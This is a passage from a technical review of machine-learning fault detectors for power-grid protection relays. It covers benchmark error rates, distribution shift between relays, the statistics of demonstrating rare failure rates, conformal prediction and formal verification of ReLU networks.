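| Detector | AUC-ROC | False trips (% of windows without a fault) | Missed trips (% of developed-fault windows) | Missed trips (% of onset windows) |
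|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted tree | 0.99999 | 0.079 | 0.007 | 2.11 |
| Convolutional network | 0.99970 | 0.078 | 0.008 | 10.83 |
| Logistic regression | 0.99931 | 0.092 | 1.99 | 29.32 |
| Unbalance reference | 0.96966 | 0.089 | 38.29 | 99.97 |

The three learned detectors have almost the same AUC-ROC, but at nearly equal false-trip rates, logistic regression missed about 280 times as many developed-fault windows as the boosted tree. The tree and the convolutional network missed similarly few of these windows, differing by far less than results varied between tests. At fault onset, however, the network missed five times as many windows as the tree.

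A detector that misses a fault in one window can still catch it in the next, which follows 2.5 milliseconds later. The tree and the network both tripped within 40 milliseconds of the start of every fault long enough to count. Logistic regression missed that limit for 0.23 percent of faults, and the reference missed it for 25.5 percent. The learned detectors had median delays of 1.3 to 1.8 milliseconds. In the slowest 5 percent of cases, logistic regression took at least 14 milliseconds and the tree at least 2.4. These delays exclude the time a real relay needs for filtering, communication and computation, and the time the breaker takes to open.

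A detector may also trip promptly and then drop its indication while the fault is still active. Logistic regression did this in 11.1 percent of episodes, and its longest run of missed windows averaged 475 milliseconds across the tests. The tree did it in 0.31 percent. This does no harm if the first positive window opens the breaker, but it could in a backup relay, because a timer like the second zone's 0.3-second timer resets when the indication disappears.

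### Which faults the detectors missed

All three learned detectors had their highest missed-trip rate among the quarter of faults with the most resistance. An arc, a branch or dry soil in the current's path adds resistance, which reduces the current and makes the fault look more like load. PROTECT-90 only includes faults up to 10 ohms, so the detectors did worst at the top of the tested range, and their behaviour beyond it is unknown. A utility could write "faults up to 10 ohms" into the operating envelope, but faults with higher resistance could still occur.

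Logistic regression also missed 4.8 percent of windows during faults from one phase to ground, but only 0.2 percent during faults from two phases to ground. The dataset contains roughly equal numbers of the four fault types. On a line where most faults are from one phase to ground, its average miss rate would be much higher than the published 1.99 percent. The tree and the network missed no more than 0.02 percent of windows for any fault type.

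Inverters are a problem for conventional overcurrent relays because they supply little fault current. Among the learned detectors, logistic regression missed 4.7 percent of windows in the fifth of episodes with the weakest current and 1.1 percent in the fifth with the strongest, while the boosted tree showed no clear trend. This is some evidence that a good learned detector can cope with weak current. PROTECT-90 is weighted toward weak sources to resemble a grid with many inverters, but these simulated sources lack the control software that shapes an inverter's current during a fault.

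The reference detector's poor result is weak evidence about conventional protection. In a short circuit across all three phases, the currents rise together and stay balanced, so the detector, which measures unbalance, has almost nothing to detect. It missed 98.6 percent of the windows in such faults. A complete relay would also use other measurements, such as the impedance used by a distance element, so the study describes the detector as a limited reference. The results don't show that learned detectors outperform the relays that utilities use.

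### False trips after the fault has cleared

Most false trips came after the fault. The boosted tree tripped in 0.006 percent of windows well before the fault, 0.011 percent of those in the last 40 milliseconds before it, and 0.138 percent of those after it cleared. Oelhaf and colleagues attribute the increase to disturbances that persist briefly in the waveforms after clearing.

After clearing, each of the four detectors tripped falsely in 0.12 to 0.16 percent of windows. An episode contains many windows, however, and one false trip is enough to disconnect a line. The boosted tree tripped falsely at least once after the fault in 11.3 percent of episodes, the convolutional network in 12.7 percent, logistic regression in 16.8 percent and the reference in 19.1 percent.

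The study's totals imply about 160 windows after clearing in each episode. At 0.138 percent per window, the tree would average 0.22 false trips per episode. If these occurred independently, about 20 percent of episodes would have at least one. The actual figure is 11.3 percent, so false trips cluster, with about two in each affected episode. If most of these clusters are short, requiring several positive windows in a row would remove many of them and delay tripping by a few milliseconds, but the study did not test this.

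On a real grid, these errors would come at a bad time. Protection usually clears a fault by disconnecting a line, and the operator then needs time to restore the N-1 margin. A false trip a fraction of a second after the fault is cleared removes another element before anyone can respond.

The tree's few false trips before the fault were instead concentrated in 0.011 percent of episodes, or about one episode per run through the dataset. The window rates imply that dozens of windows in that episode caused a false trip. The detector was apparently wrong about one combination of load, line and source for as long as it lasted. This pattern is typical of a systematic failure, but averaging over all the windows makes it look like a rare random one.

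### The price of a stricter budget

An obvious response is to allow fewer false trips, so the study repeated the threshold selection with stricter limits. The table below shows the results for the boosted tree. The equal-error row shows the threshold at which the false-trip and missed-trip rates are closest.

| False-trip budget | Threshold | False trips (% of windows) | Missed trips (% of developed-fault windows) | Episodes with a false trip after clearing (%) |
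|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.079 | 0.007 | 11.3 |
| Equal error | 0.511 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 4.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.017 | 0.195 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 1.575 | 0.2 |

Tightening the budget a hundredfold reduced the share of episodes with a false trip after clearing from 11.3 to 0.2 percent, but raised the missed-trip rate about 225-fold. The trade may still be worthwhile if the missed windows delay a trip by only a few milliseconds, but the study doesn't report how many faults went undetected for 40 milliseconds at the tighter budget, as it does for the original one.

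Which detector is better also depends on the budget. At a budget of 1 in 10,000, the convolutional network missed 0.039 percent of developed-fault windows, a fifth of the tree's rate. At 1 in 100,000, it missed 3.1 percent, twice the tree's rate, and logistic regression missed 46 percent. A utility therefore has to set its budget before it can choose a detector from a published ranking.

A threshold that meets the false-trip budget on one set of episodes can exceed it on another. With a budget of 1 in 10,000 (0.010 percent), the tree's false-trip rate on the test episodes was 0.017 percent. Even at the original budget, 17 of the 60 combinations of detector, random start and test set exceeded the limit, in the worst case by a factor of 1.9. Each threshold was based on about 320,000 windows without a fault, so the strictest budget, 1 in 100,000, allows only three false trips, and a single unusual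 episode could account for all three.

### Disturbances that are not faults

Every episode in PROTECT-90 contains a fault, so the study measured false trips only shortly before and after one. Faults begin 0.2 to 0.5 seconds into each episode, so the whole dataset contains only about 50 minutes of operation before a fault. More importantly, it has no harmless disturbances that occur independently of a fault. For example, a transformer can briefly draw a large, distorted current when an operator energises it, and a relay must not trip in response.

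The boosted tree could be vulnerable to such events because its features include sudden changes between samples and high-frequency energy, which help it detect a fault within two milliseconds but which switching can also produce. Oelhaf and colleagues say the tree's behaviour under these conditions needs separate validation, and they don't present their results as evidence that the detectors are ready for use.

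Real recordings give an idea of the difficulty. Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection*, ran a detector on 12,053 recordings from the French 90-kilovolt network. It used rules written by the researchers, rather than learned from data, to combine physical quantities such as voltage dips and unbalanced current. The recordings had no labels, so the researchers inspected 300 by hand and compared their judgement with the detector's output.

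The detector found 96.6 percent of the faults in this sample, with a median timing error of 4.2 milliseconds. But about one in five of its fault indications was false, and it correctly rejected only 76 percent of the cases without a fault. The false indications came mainly from switching and other brief disturbances that resemble faults. A simpler rule based only on how fast the current changed found 39.7 percent of the faults.

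The test shows that harmless events on a real 90-kilovolt network can trigger a detector designed to reject them, and PROTECT-90 contains no such events. Labelled field recordings are scarce, so much of the research relies on simulation. The test's error figures don't predict how often the detector would err in service, because the researchers chose the 300 recordings partly to cover each branch of its logic, including one in which 19 of 33 indications were wrong. They also counted errors per recording, so the figures aren't comparable with the per-window rates from PROTECT-90. A learned detector might do better or worse on the same recordings.

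### Missing and distorted measurements

The simulated sensors are also ideal. The signals from all eight relay locations are perfectly synchronised and free of noise, and the simulator leaves out the instrument transformers, the largest source of error in Kasztenny's list for a distance relay. Related studies have tested how degraded measurements affect classifying and locating faults, but not detecting them.

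In *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025) removed measurements from simulated faults on a power network of the same design. With complete data, a small neural network identified the fault type with an F1 score of 0.99. It did equally well without either all current signals or all voltage signals, but its score fell to between 0.85 and 0.87 when one of the three phases was missing. The researchers conclude that the model relied on comparisons between phases.

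Locating the fault depended more on voltage. The average error was 7.8 percent of the line's length with complete data, 13.4 percent without current and 20.6 percent without voltage. On the 40-ohm line, 20.6 percent is about 8.2 ohms, slightly more than the distance relay's security margin. Losing the middle substation's data doubled the error to 15.9 percent, while losing an outer one raised it to 9.2 or 10.7 percent. Sampling 800 times a second instead of 6,400 and gaps of up to 20 milliseconds had almost no effect on either task. An operating envelope for such a model should therefore specify which signals the model needs, and a relay that detects a missing phase should stop using the model's output.

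In the framework's case study, Oelhaf and colleagues distorted the signals instead of removing them and found that the best model on clean data was not always the most robust. On clean data, a neural network located faults with an average error of 10.2 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for a boosted-tree model. When the researchers clipped the current signals to imitate current transformers whose iron cores saturate and can no longer follow a large current, the neural network's error rose to 24.4 percent in the most severe case. The tree model's error did not exceed 20.6 percent in any test. The neural network was more robust at naming the fault type. Its macro-F1 stayed above 0.95 throughout, while heavy noise reduced the tree model's from 0.74 to 0.27.

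In the same case study, the conventional two-ended locator had an average error of 5.4 percent when it had to use the same 20-millisecond windows as the learned models. Waiting until the window contained only fault current reduced the error to 2.7 percent. The best learned model had an error of 9.65 percent with signals from all eight locations, and models limited to the two relays on one line had errors of about 20 percent. On the 40-ohm line, 2.7 percent is 1.1 ohms and 20 percent is 8 ohms.

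The comparison favours the conventional method, because the researchers also gave it the line's exact length and impedance, the identity of the faulted line and the type of fault. A utility normally knows its own line data fairly well, but Kasztenny allows 5 percent for errors in them, and a relay has to determine the fault type itself. With a relay at only one end of the line, the conventional method's error was 41.9 percent after 20 milliseconds and 10.9 percent after 50, while a neural network's was about 22 percent at both times. The neural network was more accurate after 20 milliseconds, or one cycle, but neither method was accurate enough at that speed to tell reliably whether a fault lay on the line or just beyond it.

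Accuracy also varied along the line, which the average does not show. The neural network with all eight locations was most accurate near the middle and least accurate towards the ends, including the far end, where a distance relay most needs accuracy.

### Error rates of relays in service

Conventional relays make mistakes too, and North American utilities have to report them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, tracks a misoperation rate for each of its regions. The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from ReliabilityFirst, a NERC regional body, defines the rate as misoperations divided by all protection-system operations. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* counts 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the western region in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3 percent. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations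 Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6 percent in 2024 for MRO, a region in the middle of the continent. That was the region's lowest rate in six years, and the paper projects a similar rate for 2025.

A learned detector's false-trip rate of 0.1 percent can't be compared directly with a relay misoperation rate of 4.3 percent, because the two are percentages of different totals. NERC's rate covers only the occasions on which protection operated. It excludes the far more numerous moments when a relay correctly did nothing, which make up most of the windows in a detector's test set. The absolute number of misoperations is more informative. The whole western region had 53 in a quarter, or about one every two days.

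The PSRC working group's warning that a 99.9 percent success rate would still mean dozens of failures a day is hard to interpret for the same reason. Faults alone cannot explain it, because the 2,000 a year on State Grid's high-voltage lines would give only two failures. The result depends on what else counts as a decision:

- **Each disturbance is a decision.** Three dozen failures a day would require 36,000 decisions a day. The group imagines thousands of protected networks, so each of, say, 3,000 networks would need about 12 disturbances a day that could fool the scheme.
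- **Each window is a decision.** A detector that classifies a window every 2.5 milliseconds makes about 35 million decisions a day. With a false-trip rate of 0.1 percent, a single relay would produce about 35,000 positive windows a day.

The warning is therefore plausible only if the scheme is exposed to many harmless disturbances or runs continuously. Counting per window exaggerates the problem, because false trips cluster and are far less common in steady operation than just after a fault. Even so, a false-trip limit of 1 in 1,000 windows, which is useful for comparing detectors in a study, would be far too loose for a relay that ran continuously and acted on every positive window.

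A protection engineer would more naturally state the budget as false trips per relay per year. One false trip in ten years would correspond to about one in 126 billion windows if errors were independent. The strictest budget in the PROTECT-90 study was 1 in 100,000. Additional logic could close part of this gap, for example by using the detector only after a conventional element has detected a disturbance. The utility would then need the detector's false-trip rate for those disturbances, which it cannot get from PROTECT-90.

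## What testing can show about rare failures

A detector that passes every test may still fail in service. The more tests it passes without a failure, the lower the failure rate an engineer can claim for it, and the calculation is the same for a relay, a valve or a neural network.

### How many successes support a claim

Suppose a detector misses a share p of faults, and each test fault is an independent draw from the faults that the detector will meet in service. The probability that it detects n test faults in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector that misses 1 fault in 100 has a 37 percent chance of detecting 100 in a row, so passing that test is weak evidence of anything better. To claim a rate below 1 in 100 at 95 percent confidence, the engineer needs a test that a detector this bad would pass no more than 5 percent of the time:

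*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)*

For 1 in 100, this gives 298.1, so the detector must catch 299 faults without a miss. For 1 in 1,000, it must catch 2,995. The number required is roughly 3 divided by the claimed miss rate. The 95 percent means that a detector with a miss rate above the claimed one would fail this test at least 95 percent of the time. The probability that this particular detector is good is a separate quantity, because it also depends on how good such detectors usually are.

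An engineer can design the test to allow one miss, but it then needs 473 faults instead of 299, or about 4,740 instead of 2,995. If the developer retrains the network to correct a miss, the count starts again from zero, because the retrained network is a different function. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same point about repaired programs, because a repair can introduce a new fault and only another long run without failure can restore confidence.

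The test faults also have to be new to the developer. The PSRC working group warns that changing a model after seeing its test results makes the estimate too optimistic. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 2,995 faults, and each version really misses 1 fault in 1,000. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If their results were independent, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one would pass.

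### One failure in a billion hours

If a continuously operating function has a constant failure rate λ, the probability of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than λ therefore takes about 3/λ hours of failure-free testing. For aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, that is 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would take 342 years. The target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

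Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

Littlewood and Strigini also argue that if a system runs for t hours without failure, an observer with no prior opinion about its failure rate should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Such an observer would therefore need a billion hours of failure-free testing to give even odds that the system will survive another billion. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and concludes that the system will probably last a million must be relying almost entirely on prior belief.

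Redundancy does not make the testing short enough to be practical, because separately written programs can fail together. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli imagine three separately written programs that vote on each output, each failing once in a million executions. With independent failures, two or more would fail together about three times in a trillion executions. An engineer can't assume independence, so the rate of joint failures would have to be measured directly, which again takes far too long.

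Faster testing can help when a function rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing for the billion-hour problem would take about 16 days. They add that real-time systems seldom have so few inputs.

Protection falls between these cases. Faults are rare, but they are also brief, so a computer could replay 2,995 one-second recordings in under an hour. False trips can happen at any moment, but utilities can tolerate a rate far higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour. To support a limit of one false trip per relay in ten years, a utility needs about 30 relay-years without a false trip, which 30 relays could accumulate in a year. The PSRC working group suggests first running new schemes in a monitoring mode, which could provide this evidence if the period included enough storms and switching operations.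 Evidence about missed trips takes much longer to collect because it requires real faults.

### How long a utility must wait for faults

The working group reports about 2,000 faults a year on State Grid's 620,000 kilometres of high-voltage lines, or one a year for every 310 kilometres. At that rate, recording 2,995 faults takes about 930,000 kilometre-years, so it would take about 9,300 years on a single 100-kilometre line. The table shows how long it would take if State Grid could count faults on all its lines together.

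| Claimed probability of a missed fault | Faults detected without a miss | Kilometre-years | Time on all 620,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 9,000 | 5 days |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 93,000 | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 930,000 | 18 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 9.3 million | 15 years |

These claims correspond to the upper limits of SIL 1 to SIL 4, but passing such a test would not be enough to achieve a SIL.

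A utility that installs the same frozen neural network everywhere can pool results from all its lines to claim a miss rate for the whole fleet, provided that the faults are roughly independent. Forty faults on one line during one storm are closer to a single test repeated 40 times than to 40 independent tests. Pooled results support a claim about a particular line only if the other lines also resemble it in whatever affects the detector, such as source strength, line length and instrument transformers.

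Suppose 1 percent of a fleet's faults occur on lines with weak sources, where the network misses 1 fault in 50, and it misses none elsewhere. Its average miss rate is then 1 in 5,000, and it has a 55 percent chance of passing the 2,995-fault test. The 1-in-1,000 claim would be correct for the fleet as a whole, but the miss rate on weak-source lines would be 20 times the claimed rate.

The PSRC working group doubts that data from one component can train a model for another, and reports that such methods have scaled poorly in published work. A utility could train a separate network for each line, but each network would then be a different function with a record of only a handful of real faults. Pooling fault records across lines is easier to defend for distance relays, because an engineer sets each relay in ohms for its own line and can calculate how a weak source affects it.

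### What simulation adds and leaves open

Simulation can produce thousands of faults in a day, including kinds a utility may never have recorded, such as a high-resistance fault during low load. Deliberately causing faults on a real line is expensive and can damage equipment, and the PSRC working group reports that many utilities are abandoning the practice.

A developer whose detector catches all of 2,995 simulated faults can claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for faults drawn from that simulator. Extending the claim to the grid requires evidence that the simulator produces the same waveforms and mix of conditions as the grid. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes how cheap computing has made very large tests feasible, so the main doubt is now whether the test equipment and the method of judging the answers are trustworthy. In power-system protection,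 judging the answers is easy because the location of each simulated fault is known. The models of instrument transformers, inverters and the surrounding grid are harder to trust. The PSRC working group therefore wants every learned method evaluated on field data, whatever data it was trained on.

Of the 119 studies that Oelhaf and colleagues reviewed, only 19 used real-world data and only two released their code or models. Most (82.5 percent) gave no access to their data, and more than half did not state the sampling frequency. An outside engineer can therefore rarely repeat a published test, let alone run the same model on recordings from another utility.

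The review attributes the shortage of recordings partly to confidentiality agreements and laws protecting critical infrastructure. Many utilities also lack the means to archive fast measurements in a usable form, and recording equipment can lose data during the fault itself. If severe faults cause more of these losses, even an archive of real recordings would contain too few severe faults. Among other improvements, Oelhaf and colleagues suggest playing real recordings into relay hardware in the laboratory. This tests the device on authentic waveforms but does not produce more of them.

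### A detector moved to another relay

Even a large test at one location may not show how a model will perform at another. In *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network at each of eight relays on a simulated 110-kilovolt grid. Each network had to detect a fault anywhere on the grid from its own relay's voltages and currents. They chose each network's threshold at the relay where it was trained, then tested the network at the other seven relays without changing the threshold.

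| | Same relay | Other relays |
|---|---|---|
| False-trip rate | 0.088 | 0.341 |
| Missed-trip rate | 0.399 | 0.318 |
| F1 score | 0.730 | 0.734 |

When the networks were tested at relays other than the ones they were trained on, the false-trip rate nearly quadrupled, but the F1 score barely changed because the networks also missed fewer faults. The size of the increase depended on where the relays were in the grid. Networks trained at the middle of three substations had an average false-trip rate of 0.67 at the outer two, but moving a network to another relay in the same substation raised the rate only to 0.096. In the worst pairing of training and test relays, the network tripped falsely in about nine out of ten windows without a fault.

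This is distribution shift, and more testing at the home relay would not have revealed it. A million extra windows there would only have made the estimate of 0.088 more precise. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues also measured how far each network's internal representation of the data differed between relays, and larger differences did not consistently go with more errors. So a utility could notice that its measurements had changed without knowing whether the detector had become worse.

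The effect may not be the same size in better detectors. The network was a deliberately simple baseline using unscaled measurements, and it missed 40 percent of fault windows even on the grid it was trained on. The paper warns against applying the figures to other designs. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) tests this problem more broadly, using simulated data from four grids between 20 and 345 kilovolts. Models tested on a grid they had not trained on detected faults much better than they located them. However, the detection task leaves out harmless switching, so it reveals little about the false trips that concern a utility most.

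### Calibrated scores

Some developers report that their model is well calibrated, which means that its scores match observed frequencies. For example, about 90 percent of the windows that a calibrated detector scores at 0.9 contain a fault. Calibration makes the score easier to interpret, but the score still isn't a failure rate.

Two detectors score 1,000 windows, 100 of which contain a fault. Detector A scores 100 windows at 0.9, and 90 of those contain a fault. It scores the other 900 at 0.011, and 10 of those contain a fault. Detector B scores every window at 0.1. Both are perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.5, A misses 10 percent of the faults and B misses all of them.

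Calibration also depends on how common faults are. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on equal numbers of windows with and without a fault. A score of 0.9 then means odds of nine to one in favour of a fault, or a 90 percent probability. In service, windows without a fault might outnumber windows with one by a million to one. If the windows of each kind look the same as before, a score of 0.9 now means odds of nine to a million, or a probability of about 1 in 111,000.

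### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds whether or not the scores are calibrated. Instead of a single answer, it returns a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. It needs labelled examples that the developer did not use for training, known as the calibration set. With 19 such windows, each from a separate event, the procedure is as follows:

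1. For each window, subtract the model's score for the correct answer from 1. If the model gives "fault" 0.93 and there was a fault, the result is 0.07. If there was no fault, the correct answer scored only 0.07 and the result is 0.93. This number, the nonconformity score, is high when the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 19 numbers and take the 18th smallest, since 18 is 90 percent of 19 + 1. Suppose it is 0.60.
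3. For a new window, calculate the nonconformity score for each possible answer and keep every answer at or below 0.60.

If the new window's fault score is 0.93, "fault" has a nonconformity of 0.07 and "no fault" has 0.93, so the set contains only "fault". If the fault score is 0.55, the two values are 0.45 and 0.55, and the set contains both answers, which indicates to the relay only that the model's prediction is uncertain.

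The guarantee requires the new window and the other 19 to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived was equally likely. The nonconformity score of the new window's correct answer is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18. The guarantee holds however poor the network is, but *Conformal Calibration* (2025) points out that a poor network's sets may become too large to be useful.

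*Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) writes the guarantee for fault detection as:

*P(correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α*

Here α is the accepted error rate, and the probability is an average over all the data that might have arrived. When only 5 percent of windows contain a fault, a 90 percent guarantee could hold even if the set left out "fault" for every one of those windows.

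Using a separate calibration set for each class closes this gap. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) uses this variant, called Mondrian conformal prediction, to give separate guarantees for feasible and infeasible solutions to an optimisation problem. In protection, it would guarantee that the prediction sets include "fault" for, say, 99.9 percent of faults. But the rank rule requires at least 999 recorded faults for this, which would take about 310,000 kilometre-years of State Grid lines to collect. With fewer faults, the method can only keep the guarantee by including "fault" in every set.

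Even 999 faults are not enough for the confidence calculated earlier, because the guarantee also averages over lucky and unlucky calibration sets. With 999 faults and the limit set at their highest nonconformity score, the prediction sets would leave out more than 1 fault in 1,000 about 37 percent of the time. Reducing that risk to 5 percent takes 2,995 faults, the same number as in the failure-free test, so the method does not reduce the number of recordings needed for that confidence.

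The guarantee also does not apply to any individual fault. Most of the permitted errors could fall on high-resistance faults, and *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) states that no method can guarantee correct coverage for each kind of input. When a wind farm connects or the grid's layout changes, new faults are not exchangeable with the old ones, so the guarantee no longer holds. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which applies the method to a space launcher, similarly warns about test data that differ from the calibration data.

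The method is better suited to grid planning, where ordinary operation supplies plenty of data and an occasional error is tolerable. *Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies* (2026) uses it to decide how much capacity to keep free on each line. It calculates how each past deviation from expected conditions would change the load on every line, then sorts these changes separately for each line and direction. With 99 past deviations and a 95 percent target, the margin is the 95th smallest change. If that is 40 megawatts, the planned load on a 500-megawatt line can be at most 460 megawatts.

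This guarantee applies to one line at a time. On a grid with 100 such lines, each at exactly 95 percent, an average of five would exceed their margins in a given direction. *Enhancing Electricity-System Resilience with Adaptive Robust Optimization and Conformal Uncertainty Characterization* (2025) addresses a similar problem in power outage prediction by calculating a separate range for the total across all regions.

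### The comparison with conventional software

The same statistical limit applies to conventional software, which regulators accept anyway. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while another states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In practice, regulators rely largely on the quality of the development process. A supporter of learned functions can reasonably ask why a neural network should have to meet a standard of proof that conventional software does not.

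One answer is that the process argument is weak even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n projects where it was used. For someone with no prior opinion of the method, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. Later, in 2011, they complained that engineers still did not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about a product. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be extremely rare are often wrong.

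For conventional software, however, Littlewood and Strigini argue that reviews and proofs are evidence that a program contains no faults, rather than that it fails at some particular low rate. A reviewer can check every line of a short program with a clear specification, such as the 32-ohm rule, and may reasonably conclude that it is probably correct. If it is, it will have no systematic failures however long it runs.

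This part of the argument does not apply to a typical learned detector. Its developer knows that it makes errors, because the test results include some, and nobody can review its weights against a requirement line by line. A careful process can show that the labels are right, that the training and test data are separate and that the software runs the network as intended. These checks remove some causes of failure, but the detector still has an error rate that developers can measure only with data.

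Conventional relays also have long service records, which the PSRC working group cites as a very high standard for any replacement. Learned functions could build up such records too. The group recommends starting at non-critical points on the grid and regularly comparing the results with a conventional method. But each record applies to only one fixed version of a learned function, so a utility that retrains the function every year will never have more than a year of evidence about the version in service.

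## Mathematical proof of a trained network's behaviour

However many inputs a developer tests, most possible inputs remain untried. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many at once. An engineer chooses a region R of possible inputs and a property that the output should have, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. For a fault detector with score f(x) and trip threshold τ, the claim that it never trips within the region is:

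*f(x) < τ for every x in R*

A successful proof needs no confidence level, because it doesn't depend on how often each input occurs. If the claim is false, some verifiers return a counterexample, an input on which the network breaks the property. An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) argues that with such methods, grid operators no longer depend on the quality of the test data. Operators still need the engineer to have chosen the right region and property.

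### Bounds and cases, worked by hand

Most of these verifiers work on networks whose non-linear function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others. A unit is called active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once we know which units are active, the whole network reduces to a linear formula.

Suppose a tiny detector has two inputs, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and trips when its output reaches 0.3:

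*output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)*

Bound propagation, the method that takes the least computation, calculates the range of possible values at each layer from the ranges at the layer before. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does x₁ + x₂ − 1. Each ReLU therefore returns at most 0.2, and the output is at most 0.4, which doesn't rule out a trip. The bound is loose because the first unit reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.4 and the second only when x₂ is 0.6, so they can't both reach it at once.

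A tighter form of bound propagation tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never above the line 0.5z + 0.1. Adding the lines for the two units cancels x₂ and leaves x₁ − 0.3, so the output is at most 0.3. This bound still doesn't prove that the detector won't trip, because a score of exactly 0.3 would trip it.

The exact method considers every combination of active and inactive units:

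- If both are inactive, the output is 0.
- If only the first is active, the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2.
- If only the second is active, the output is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is also at most 0.2.
- If both are active, the output is 2x₁ − 1, which is again at most 0.2.

The true maximum is 0.2, so the detector cannot trip anywhere in the region.

Engineers usually give these cases to a solver as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable b that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. For a unit in this example with input z and output a, the constraints are:

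*a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ 0.2b, a ≤ z + 0.2(1 − b)*

Setting b to 1 forces a to equal z, and setting it to 0 forces a to be 0. The solver then searches for the largest output that satisfies all the constraints.

Every additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so two units can have four and 300 can have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

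Practical verifiers use bounds to avoid checking most of these cases. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026), which studies tighter bounds, includes a network with four hidden units. Interval bounds show that the input to one unit always lies between 1 and 3, so that unit is always active and only eight of the 16 combinations remain. A verifier can also use a bound to skip checking a group of cases separately. In the two-unit detector, when the first unit is inactive, the output is at most 0.2 whether or not the second is active, so the verifier doesn't need to check those two cases separately.

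Bound propagation alone is faster, but it may be inconclusive. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) calls it incomplete and treats a failed bound as "unknown" rather than unsafe. *VeriFlow* (2024) says such methods cannot return a counterexample, so the engineer doesn't learn whether the network is unsafe or the bound is too loose.

### Collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft

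Katz and colleagues applied exact verification to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system uses another aircraft's position, heading and speed to choose one of five instructions: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn ("clear of conflict"). The original version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. An array of 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs, could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give wrong advice between the tested points.

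The solver, Reluplex, splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when it cannot resolve the unit otherwise. These are some of the properties it checked:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit (a low score is good) | Proved on 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 |
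| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | Proved on 1 network, counterexamples on 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved on 42 networks | 11 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on the 1 network tested | – |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the new advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample on the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

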